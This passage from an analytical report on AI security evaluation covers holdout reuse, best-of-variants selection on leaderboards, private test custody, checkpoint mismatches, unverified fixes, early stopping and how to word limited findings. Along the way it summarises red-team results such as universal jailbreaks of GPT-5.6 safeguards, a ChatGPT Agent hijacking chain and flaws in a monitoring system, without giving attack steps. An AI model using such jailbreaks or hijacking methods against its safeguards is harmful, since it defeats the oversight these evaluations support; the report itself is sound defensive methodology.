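*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the effect in a simulation. It used 10,000 training records and a holdout set of another 10,000, kept aside to test the finished model. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a randomly chosen label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in the training data, checked each one against the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest that passed. The model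 scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst, despite using the holdout only for checking, had kept variables that happened to fit it.

If the analyst fixes the list of models before testing any, a standard statistical correction is enough. The correction fails when developers use the scores of earlier models to develop each new one, as they normally do.

### The best of 20 variants

The simplest way to misuse a private set is to test many variants of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good variants, each with a 50% chance of solving any given task. An evaluator scores all 20 on 100 private tasks, with one attempt per task. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

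√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

50% + 1.87 × 5 points ≈ 59%

If a developer tests 20 variants on 100 tasks each, and every variant has a true success rate of 50%, there is a 44% chance that at least one scores 60% or more. The 95% Wilson interval for 60 successes in 100 starts just above 50%, so a developer who published only that score would seem to have good evidence that the model's true rate was above 50%. In a test of resistance to attacks, the developer would instead choose the variant with the lowest attack success rate. If all 20 had a true rate of 50%, the expected lowest score would be about 41%.

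The effect is larger on smaller tests. With 1,000 tasks, the best of the 20 would score about 53% on average. With ten runs each on one cyber range, the best would succeed in almost eight on average.

The best-documented real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Developers could try unreleased models on the Arena before launch, though it doesn't test security and its prompts come from the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.

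To measure the advantage of testing several variants, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

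LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena, which runs the site, says the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the share of comparisons won from 50% to less than 52%. The gain then fades as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

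LMArena replies that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores for the same model is selecting for noise. LMArena had also said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

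LMArena is probably right that choosing among variants has a small effect after thousands of votes. Most security tests are far smaller, so it could distort their results much more. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing the score of every submitted variant and limiting how many a developer may test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, a score would stay "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

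An evaluator with a private test set can do better by testing the chosen variant on new tasks and reporting only that result. In the invented example, the expected score would fall back to 50%, while averaging the old and new results would still give about 55%.

### Custody and limited feedback

One remedy is for an independent body to hold the tasks and run the tests. The developer can give this body either the model itself or remote access to it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that central testing creates bottlenecks and that using a developer's servers can still expose the tasks.

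*Double Blind Evals* proposes a way to run a private test without the developer giving the evaluator its model or the evaluator giving the developer its tasks. The developer publishes a mock version of the model's interface, which the evaluator uses to write and debug the test. The two sides then send the model and the tasks over encrypted connections to a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents encrypted. Both still have to trust the hardware, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes of such enclaves in general.

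The custodian should have no stake in the results. AgentRedBench's maintainers built a guard, a program that looks for attacks in what an agent reads, and trained it on benchmark records that competitors can't get. The guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in four services left out of its training data, but the same two language models wrote both the training and test attacks. When a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the attacks, the guard caught 85.5%. "Held-out data" can therefore mean new services, attacks written by new models, or both, and a report should specify which.

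A custodian can also make a holdout last longer by returning less information about it. Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout to do this. The analyst calculates a result on the training data, and the method compares it with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst can get no more results from the holdout.

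The mathematical guarantee needs a large holdout, because the required size grows with 1/τ², where τ is the error the analyst will tolerate. For an error of five percentage points, 1/τ² alone is 400, which is more tasks than most security tests have. A small test can still limit the feedback developers receive. Dingeto and Leeney normally return only overall rates and rates by type of attack or service. Developers can ask for a verdict on each scenario, except those in a hidden part of the set that changes with every new version.

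### Proving that the test did not change

Even an honest custodian may be tempted to drop an awkward task after seeing the scores. A cryptographic hash can show that no task was dropped. It is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string.

1. The evaluator puts the tasks, the answers and the scoring program into one file, and adds a long random string.
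2. The evaluator calculates the hash of this file and publishes it with a date before testing starts.
3. After the test, the evaluator gives the file to an auditor, or publishes it once the set is no longer in use.
4. The auditor or any reader calculates the hash again and checks that it matches.

Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. As *IMMACULATE* explains, a commitment should be binding, so the evaluator can't replace the file later, and hiding, so the hash doesn't reveal the file's contents. The random string helps hide the contents, because without it somebody could guess a short file, such as a list of yes-or-no answers, and use the hash to confirm the guess.

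*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, published commitments of this kind for 1,200 hidden items. One hash fixes the numbers in each item, and others fix the wording and the scoring program. The maintainers generate the items from a secret key, so if the items leak, they can make a new test of the same kind with a new key.

A hash doesn't show that the tasks are relevant or correctly scored, that nobody leaked them, or that the evaluator reported every run. An evaluator could also publish the hashes of ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so the commitment has to name one set and the evaluation that will use it.

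### Samples, halves and old sets

Readers can judge a private test set better if they see part of it. Under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit for a sample task only if the report says whether the task is representative. In their example, the task is at the 54th percentile of difficulty. For dangerous material, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator created and checked the test set, and perhaps adding artificial examples. A report on hacking tasks could also give the range of times that human experts needed and the share of tasks that an older, well-known model solves.

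Another remedy is to publish half of the tasks and withhold the rest. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those tasks or trained on similar ones. Suppose it solves 70 of 100 public tasks and 50 of 100 private ones. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 7 to 33 points, which is good evidence of a real difference. If it had solved only 60 public tasks, the interval would be about −4 to 24 points, which is consistent with no difference.

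The evaluator has to divide the tasks between the public and private sets at random, or a gap between the scores may only reflect a difference in difficulty. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that the agent Codex averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the public tasks and 0.995 on newly generated private ones. The paper found no sign of contamination, but it notes that the private tasks might have been slightly easier, which could have hidden a small effect.

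Similar scores on the public and private halves of a test can also mean that both halves have leaked. ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks are becoming known. It also releases a new version of the test about once a year.

When an evaluator retires a set, publishing it lets outsiders check past results and compare the tasks with the hash. Security tasks need replacing particularly often. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers kept using intrusion detection data from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years. They recommend keeping some stable tasks to measure trends and adding new ones from recent vulnerabilities and competitions. AgentRedBench's new versions add scenarios but never remove or change old ones. This keeps past results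 traceable, but any scenario that leaks or turns out to be faulty continues to affect results.

Some details, such as an attack that still works, will remain too dangerous to publish. In these cases, the attestation that McCaslin and colleagues propose can help, provided the independent body did more than receive the files. Its statement should cover whether the tasks match their description, whether the scoring works and whether the report includes every variant tested. The evaluator also needs to be able to repeat the tests. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which measures discrimination by agents, has an audit procedure for its private half but states that its safeguards work only for entries the maintainers can rerun themselves.

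### Two programmes that withhold data

In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on sequestered data, kept isolated from developers and the public. NIST's overview (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers contribute an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST acts as a neutral third party and will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

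The programme is still small and does not yet test security. It started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST, the first tasks involve analysing images and cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks or datasets, so it could add a security test later.

NIST's *FAQs* say that readers should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, although some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many datasets. More evaluators should state this limit. NIST also says that its results are not endorsements.

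Gray Swan has used several of these remedies in a security evaluation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark. They published the scenarios and the scoring software but withheld all but 95 of the attacks. Those 95 had succeeded against an open-weight Qwen model but failed against every closed model. AISI and CAISI received the full data, so they can run the benchmark themselves. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model.

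Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones to improve their defences. Dziemian (2026) says in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that the withheld part keeps the benchmark useful for future tests and that Gray Swan plans to renew it every quarter. But if a developer trains on the attacks it received, its next model's score on the whole benchmark will partly measure that training. A report should therefore give separate results for the attacks the developer received and those it didn't.

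### How much to withhold

ISED argues for withholding a large share of any test set. Developers can train on artificial tasks generated from the published ones, so withholding only a few tasks would not reduce the risk much. Evaluators can ask developers to filter out files that contain a marker called a canary string, but ISED doubts that anything public can reliably be kept out of training data. It considers government institutes and other impartial bodies well suited to hold the withheld tasks. Evaluators have not yet settled how large the withheld share should be.

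Releasing a test set lets outsiders find mistakes in it, which is partly why ISED generally prefers openness. Tencent released all of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which includes security tasks, so that anyone could audit it. Tencent based the tasks on real software changes and business situations but rewrote the instructions so that a model couldn't simply recall the original text. This protects against recall in the first models tested, but later models may train on the released tasks.

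Evaluators can partly reconcile these positions by publishing different parts of the evaluation at different times. They can nearly always publish the method, the scoring rules, a representative sample of tasks and the number of variants tested alongside the results. They can release the remaining tasks when they retire the set, except for attacks that still work. An evaluator who never plans to publish the tasks or show them to an outside body is asking readers for much more trust.

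### What a private score supports

Suppose an evaluator wrote 100 new capture-the-flag tasks and published their hash. The developer submitted only the released version of its agent, which solved 50 tasks with one attempt at each. The report can say:

> The released version of the agent solved 50 of 100 capture-the-flag tasks that its developer had not seen before the test. It was the only version we tested on these tasks.

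The secrecy makes it unlikely that the agent had memorised the answers, but it doesn't make the tasks any more like a real network. The result therefore does not support this sentence:

> Private testing shows that the agent can break into about half of all company networks.

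## Judgements made before testing is finished

The evaluator of those 100 private tasks had finished testing and had tested the released version. People often make a readiness judgement, a statement that an agent is fit for release or use, without having done either. The developer may release a different checkpoint from the one evaluators tested, or may have fixed a flaw without anyone checking the fix. Some planned tests may not have run. Evaluators may also have followed the results as they came in and stopped testing once the results looked good.

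Each of these leaves a different gap in the evidence, so anyone who reports a "preliminary" judgement also has to state what evidence is missing and whether it could change the decision.

### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

In AISI's first tests, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the model and reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

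The doubling on The Last Ones, from three successes in 10 attempts to six in 10, is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would still divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

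One genuine success on Cooling Tower is enough to show, without a statistical test, that the newer checkpoint can complete the range. It is harder to say how much better it is than the older checkpoint, because AISI did not state how many attempts the older one had. If it had ten, a split of three successes to none would occur by chance 21% of the time. On the same assumption, a difference as large as the combined one across both ranges would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but these runs alone don't establish it.

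AISI's April report was accurate about the version it tested, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint. Anyone still using the April result to judge the risk to industrial equipment would have underestimated a version those partners already had.

### Which version the system cards cover

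Readers can allow for such differences only if they know which checkpoint each test used. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers every result with a single sentence, which states that the tests used a "near-final release checkpoint". Three later cards give more detail: xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

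| Card | Versions behind the developer's figures | Versions given to outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (April) | Final deployed checkpoint unless stated otherwise | An early snapshot, for tests of its refusals |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | For older models, recent versions, so scores may differ slightly from earlier cards | For SecureBio's biology tests, two pre-release checkpoints and a "railfree" version of Sol |
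| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Final snapshots unless stated otherwise | Different iterations, for example with and without harmlessness training |

xAI and Anthropic used the final version by default for their own tests, while outside testers received other versions. The most independent evidence may therefore be about a model that nobody can use. That can be deliberate, as when evaluators ask for a version without safeguards. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work gives scores for the "strongest reported configurations" without matching each one to a checkpoint.

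Small discrepancies between documents can also change a comparison. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven of ten. AISI had earlier published three of ten for GPT-5.5. Fisher's test comparing the two models gives p ≈ 0.07 if GPT-5.5 had two successes and p ≈ 0.18 if it had three. The two GPT-5.5 figures may come from different snapshots or runs, and a checkpoint identifier and date beside each would show which.

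Scores can change after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Between copies, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known browser bugs, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

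OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. That may explain small revisions, but a score that doubles because of an unavailable setting is effectively a score for a different product. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, is not surprised by late changes but wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

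If evaluators have run the full set of tests only on an earlier checkpoint, they can repeat a small part of the set on the final one. Ten runs would reveal a collapse in resistance to attack, but probably not a modest decline.

### "Fixed", "no longer reproducible" and "retested"

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had patched flaws they had found, but that they had not verified the patches. Reports use several terms for repairs, and these terms have different meanings.

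"Fixed" means that the developer changed something to remove the flaw, whether or not anyone has tested the change.

"No longer reproducible" means that somebody repeated the original attack and it failed. It may have failed because of the repair or by chance. If an attack used to work 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten repeats would all fail even without a repair. At least 29 independent attempts must all fail before the 95% upper bound on the success rate drops below 10%. The attack may also have stopped working because the test environment changed, or because the repair blocks only one particular wording.

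"Retested" means that somebody ran a stated test on the changed version. It doesn't imply that the agent passed, so a report needs to give the result, who ran the test and what it included. A good retest includes the original attack, new variations on it, and some ordinary tasks to check that the repair hasn't stopped the agent from doing its job.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much these claims can differ. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests without a redesign. An attacker who used it against the model's safeguards could solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI added further mitigations, the same attack solved none of them. OpenAI limits its claim to that attack.

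AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. That expectation seems right. When every round of repairs has been followed by another successful attack, a developer can say it has addressed the attacks it knows about, but there is little reason to believe that the safeguards now hold.

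Sometimes nobody can retest in time. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The accurate summary is that an earlier version failed and the final one was untested, which a table with only "pass" and "fail" columns cannot record.

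### Planned tests that did not run

OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks on the GPT-5.6 models because it had trouble moving the rest to its own infrastructure. An agent that solved 80% of those 34 would score between 68% and 83% on all 40, depending on how many of the other six it solved. Readers can calculate this range because OpenAI disclosed both the number of tasks it ran and the total.

Gaps in testing matter most when a test is already small. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol nine challenges at the highest difficulty of its FrontierCyber test and gave GPT-5.5 12. The numbers differed because device availability varied. Neither model solved any, but with so few attempts, the 95% upper bound on Sol's success rate is 28%.

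An unfinished evaluation can still support firm statements. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The planned deadline for releasing the model's weights, which would let anyone download it, was four days later. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 tasks. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI state that K3's overall score has a wider confidence interval than other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark.

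More testing could change only some of these findings. K3 completed one attack, which is enough to show that it can attack a small, weakly defended network when somebody directs it to and gives it access. The finding that K3 is well below the leading models is more provisional, because other tasks or a better scaffold might narrow the gap. Readers would benefit if every preliminary report marked which of its findings further tests could overturn.

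### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a company will accept an agent once 60 prompt injection attempts in a row have failed. An agent with a true attack success rate of 5% would pass a single test of 60 independent attempts about 4.6% of the time. But if the testers continue until 60 attempts in a row fail, the same agent is certain to pass eventually, after about 414 attempts on average. A reader who sees only the last 60 attempts can't tell which procedure the testers used.

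Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Suppose two agents are equally good, and the evaluator checks for a significant difference at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the results, stopping as soon as one appears. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall risk of a false alarm as 14% for five equally spaced checks, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. The risk for five checks would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if they were independent, but it is lower because each check includes the earlier results.

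Pocock's figures are for measurements that follow a bell curve, but success-or-failure data behave similarly. The simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* had a false alarm rate above 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

The simplest correction is to use a stricter threshold at every look. With Pocock's method and five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method instead requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of kidney treatment, uses thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three looks. Allowing the trial to stop early in this way raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560.

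Evaluators who want to check results after every run can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to hold simultaneously. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only for a number of queries fixed in advance, whereas a confidence sequence remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. The intervals in a confidence sequence are usually wider than ordinary ones.

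Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether it is high or low. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that does this. It tracks the range of plausible success rates for each task and for the whole group of tasks, and stops collecting data when the range is narrower than a chosen width or has stopped shrinking. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. Using it would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials while changing the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

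Early stopping is a problem for security tests because success rates near zero look precise after few attempts. If an agent fails its first hundred attempts, the range around its estimated success rate is narrow, but one success in the next hundred could be the most important result of the evaluation. Optstop therefore treats the range as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. The nine settings, none of which was a hacking test, did not trigger this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch examines the safeguard separately. An evaluator could first use optstop's "shadow mode", which runs the full test and records where the tool would have stopped.

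An evaluator can report a vulnerability as soon as one attack succeeds, but stopping there inflates the estimated success rate. If an attack works 10% of the time, an evaluator who always stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts will report 26% on average.

### Verdicts in other fields

Testing laboratories, security certifiers and auditors also have to report on uncertain or incomplete evidence, and they have standard verdicts for it.

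ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to have a decision rule when it declares that a product is within a limit. The rule sets out how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. Many rules use a guard band, a safety margin that makes the laboratory's limit stricter than the official one. Guidance from ILAC, the international organisation for laboratory accreditation, describes a guard-band rule with four verdicts. The table adapts that rule to an invented company that will accept an attack success rate of up to 5%. It assumes 400 independent attempts and uses Wilson intervals.

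| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.9% | Pass |
| 12 | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | Conditional pass |
| 24 | 6% | 4.1% to 8.8% | Conditional fail |
| 36 | 9% | 6.6% to 12.2% | Fail |

Five percent of 400 attacks is 20, but an agent gets a clear pass against a 5% limit only if 11 or fewer succeed. The company should choose both the limit and the rule for a clear pass before testing.

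AI evaluators could immediately adopt a rule from the Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators give each requirement a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has done the work to change it. The product passes only if every requirement does, so an unfinished test can never count as a pass.

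A Common Criteria certificate also applies to a particular version of a product. If the vendor changes the product, it has to show that the change has little effect on security or have the product evaluated again. This rule is harder to apply to AI agents because further training can alter any part of a model's behaviour, whereas engineers can often trace which functions a change in ordinary software affects. Vendors would therefore struggle to show that a new checkpoint is a minor change without testing it.

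Evaluators should not use "inconclusive" to soften bad results. In its September card, Anthropic reports inconclusive results from a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic has sound reasons for calling the result inconclusive, because the test used simulated people and appears to have reached the limit of what it can measure. But the result is still evidence of danger, and readers should not treat it as a partial pass.

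When financial auditors can't get enough evidence, their response depends on how much of a company's accounts the possible errors could affect. If the possible errors are important but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the matter described. If they are important and could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. In both cases the auditor has to explain why.

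The same distinction applies to agent evaluations. Evaluators can give a qualified judgement if they have tested everything except an agent's calendar tool and the buyer can switch that tool off. They should disclaim judgement if they have tested only a checkpoint that differs from the released one in unknown ways.

### A conditional readiness statement

A single statement can combine these practices to permit use of an agent within limits while testing continues. The table shows one for an invented bank whose agent reads customers' email.

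| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgement | The agent may read customers' email and draft replies. It may not send messages or prepare payments. |
| Version and evidence | Release 4.2 with the supplier's standard safeguards. Eight of 400 independent injection attempts succeeded, against a limit of 5% set before testing. |
| Open items | The supplier says it has fixed a flaw in how the agent opens attachments, but nobody has retested it. Tests of the web browser tool are incomplete. |
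| Conditions | Attachments and the browser tool stay switched off. An employee approves every reply. |
| Owner | The bank's head of security, who can withdraw permission without asking the department that uses the agent. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027. Permission ends on that date unless the owner renews it on the basis of new results. |
| Triggers for withdrawal | A new model version or safeguard setting; a confirmed hijacking; a published attack that works on this agent; a breach of any condition. |

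Each condition addresses one open item. If the bank couldn't switch attachments off, the unverified fix would no longer be a limited gap, and the evaluator would have to retest the fix or withhold the judgement.

The owner should be a person or post with the authority to stop the agent. A committee that meets every quarter would be a poor choice, since an attack can spread in hours. The owner also needs to know when a trigger has occurred, so the supplier has to announce every version change, even when the product's name stays the same, and somebody at the bank has to look for hijackings.

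An expiry date matters because provisional permissions tend to become permanent. It requires the people who want to keep the agent to produce the missing evidence, rather than leaving the bank to find a reason to stop using it. Three months is a guess, but it seems reasonable given that AISI's estimate for Mythos Preview changed within weeks.

### When to withhold a judgement

The best argument for provisional judgements is that developers and buyers will make decisions before testing is finished anyway. AISI notes that evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time for them. The private organisations that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 had access from 3 June, and OpenAI's card is dated 9 July. If they had waited to try everything before reporting, OpenAI could not have acted on their findings before launch. Short access can also help evaluators test better later.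 In 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released version.

In the same project, a report written after CAISI's first analysis would have described a serious weakness as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that other protections prevented attackers from exploiting them. After further analysis, CAISI combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking in an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites.

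People also drop the conditions on provisional judgements when they repeat them. A developer may quote "government testers found no serious problems" and leave out that the testers had only five days. STREAM's requirement to disclose how long staff had to consider the results would help a careful reader, but not somebody who sees only the headline. If evaluators always produce some kind of approval by launch day, developers also have little reason to give them more time.

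Evidence of danger should usually be published early, even if it is incomplete. A false alarm can do harm, but defenders can use a genuine warning. Reassurance should meet a higher standard, because more testing can easily reverse it. AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 was useful before the weights were released because it gave defenders a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A provisional statement that K3 was safe to release would have been much harder to justify, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

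For other decisions, an evaluator can ask whether the missing evidence could reverse the judgement, and whether someone could then undo the decision before it caused serious harm. The bank can switch its agent off within minutes, so a conditional judgement with a short expiry is reasonable. If the agent could move money without approval, one undiscovered attack might empty accounts before the owner found out. The evaluator should then withhold the judgement and state which tests are missing and how long they would take.

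## How to word a limited finding

Most people encounter an evaluator's published judgement as a single sentence quoted from the report. In its draft, NIST therefore asks for "qualified claims", which state their own conditions. AISI wrote a good example for its time horizons, which estimate the length of hacking task a model can complete.

### AISI's sentence about time horizons

In its post on the speed of progress, AISI states its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a full sentence with seven parts, rather than shortening it to "16 minutes at 80% reliability". Omitting any of the seven would mislead some readers.

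| Part of AISI's sentence | What a reader might wrongly infer without it |
|---|---|
| "We estimate that" | AISI measured the 16 minutes directly |
| "in our testing setup" | A better scaffold would make no difference |
| "with 2.5M tokens per task" | The model can't do more on a larger budget |
| "Claude Sonnet 4.5" | The figure describes AI models in general, including newer ones |
| "would succeed 80% of the time" | The model always completes tasks of this length and never completes longer ones |
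| "at cyber tasks taking human experts 16 minutes" | The model itself needs 16 minutes |
| "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite" | The figure holds for any security work, including attacks on defended networks |

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those, so estimates of long time horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones.

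The success level matters most when somebody compares two estimates. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 50% reliability on software tasks. Not all of the gap between that figure and AISI's 16 minutes reflects an advance, because part of it comes from METR's easier success level and part from the different tasks and set-up.

Budgets also differ within AISI's own work. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. According to the chart's caption, each model had five runs of up to 50 million tokens, 20 times the budget used for the time horizons. A reader who saw only the 73% figure would not know about the larger budget.

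AISI's sentence still lacks an uncertainty interval. The post shows the uncertainty as shaded bands on a chart, but people who quote the sentence won't usually include the chart. Adding the interval in brackets after "16 minutes" would fix this.

A press report from April 2026 shows how much a summary can leave out. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* covered an open letter to business leaders from the business secretary, Liz Kendall. It reported that, according to AISI, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months". AISI later published its estimate, dated February, that the length of narrow hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability and 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model moved this figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

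"Capabilities" covers much more than the length of one type of task, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The doubling time matters too, because doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year and 64-fold growth in two, while doubling every 4.7 months means about sixfold and 34-fold. The four-month figure may come from rounding or from another AISI estimate. AISI describes its curve as an imperfect fit to past results, not a prediction, so neither calculation is an AISI forecast.

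### What AISI tested on Zero Energy

AISI's December 2026 evaluation on the Zero Energy cyber range has far too many conditions to state in one sentence. It tested whether a model could find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody had deliberately left one. AISI published a blog post and a technical report on the evaluation, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

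AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. According to Help Net Security, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has separate Windows domains for the company's offices, system management and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for signs of attack.

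AISI turned the internet off and gave each agent standard hacking tools and its objective, recovering the administrator's password hash, but no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

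For repeat runs on this one network, 12 successes in 12 give an exact 95% interval of 74% to 100%.

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret from a summary. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) introduces them by stating that Sol did not solve the range "in any attempt", and news articles repeated this phrase without giving the number of attempts. If Sol had three attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be 63%, and if it had 12, the bound would be 22%. Even with only three attempts for Sol, a result of 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and none for Sol would occur by chance one time in 455 if the two models were equally good. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol" is therefore well supported, but the support for "GPT-5.6 Sol can't do this" depends on how many attempts Sol had.

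### Limits that point in opposite directions

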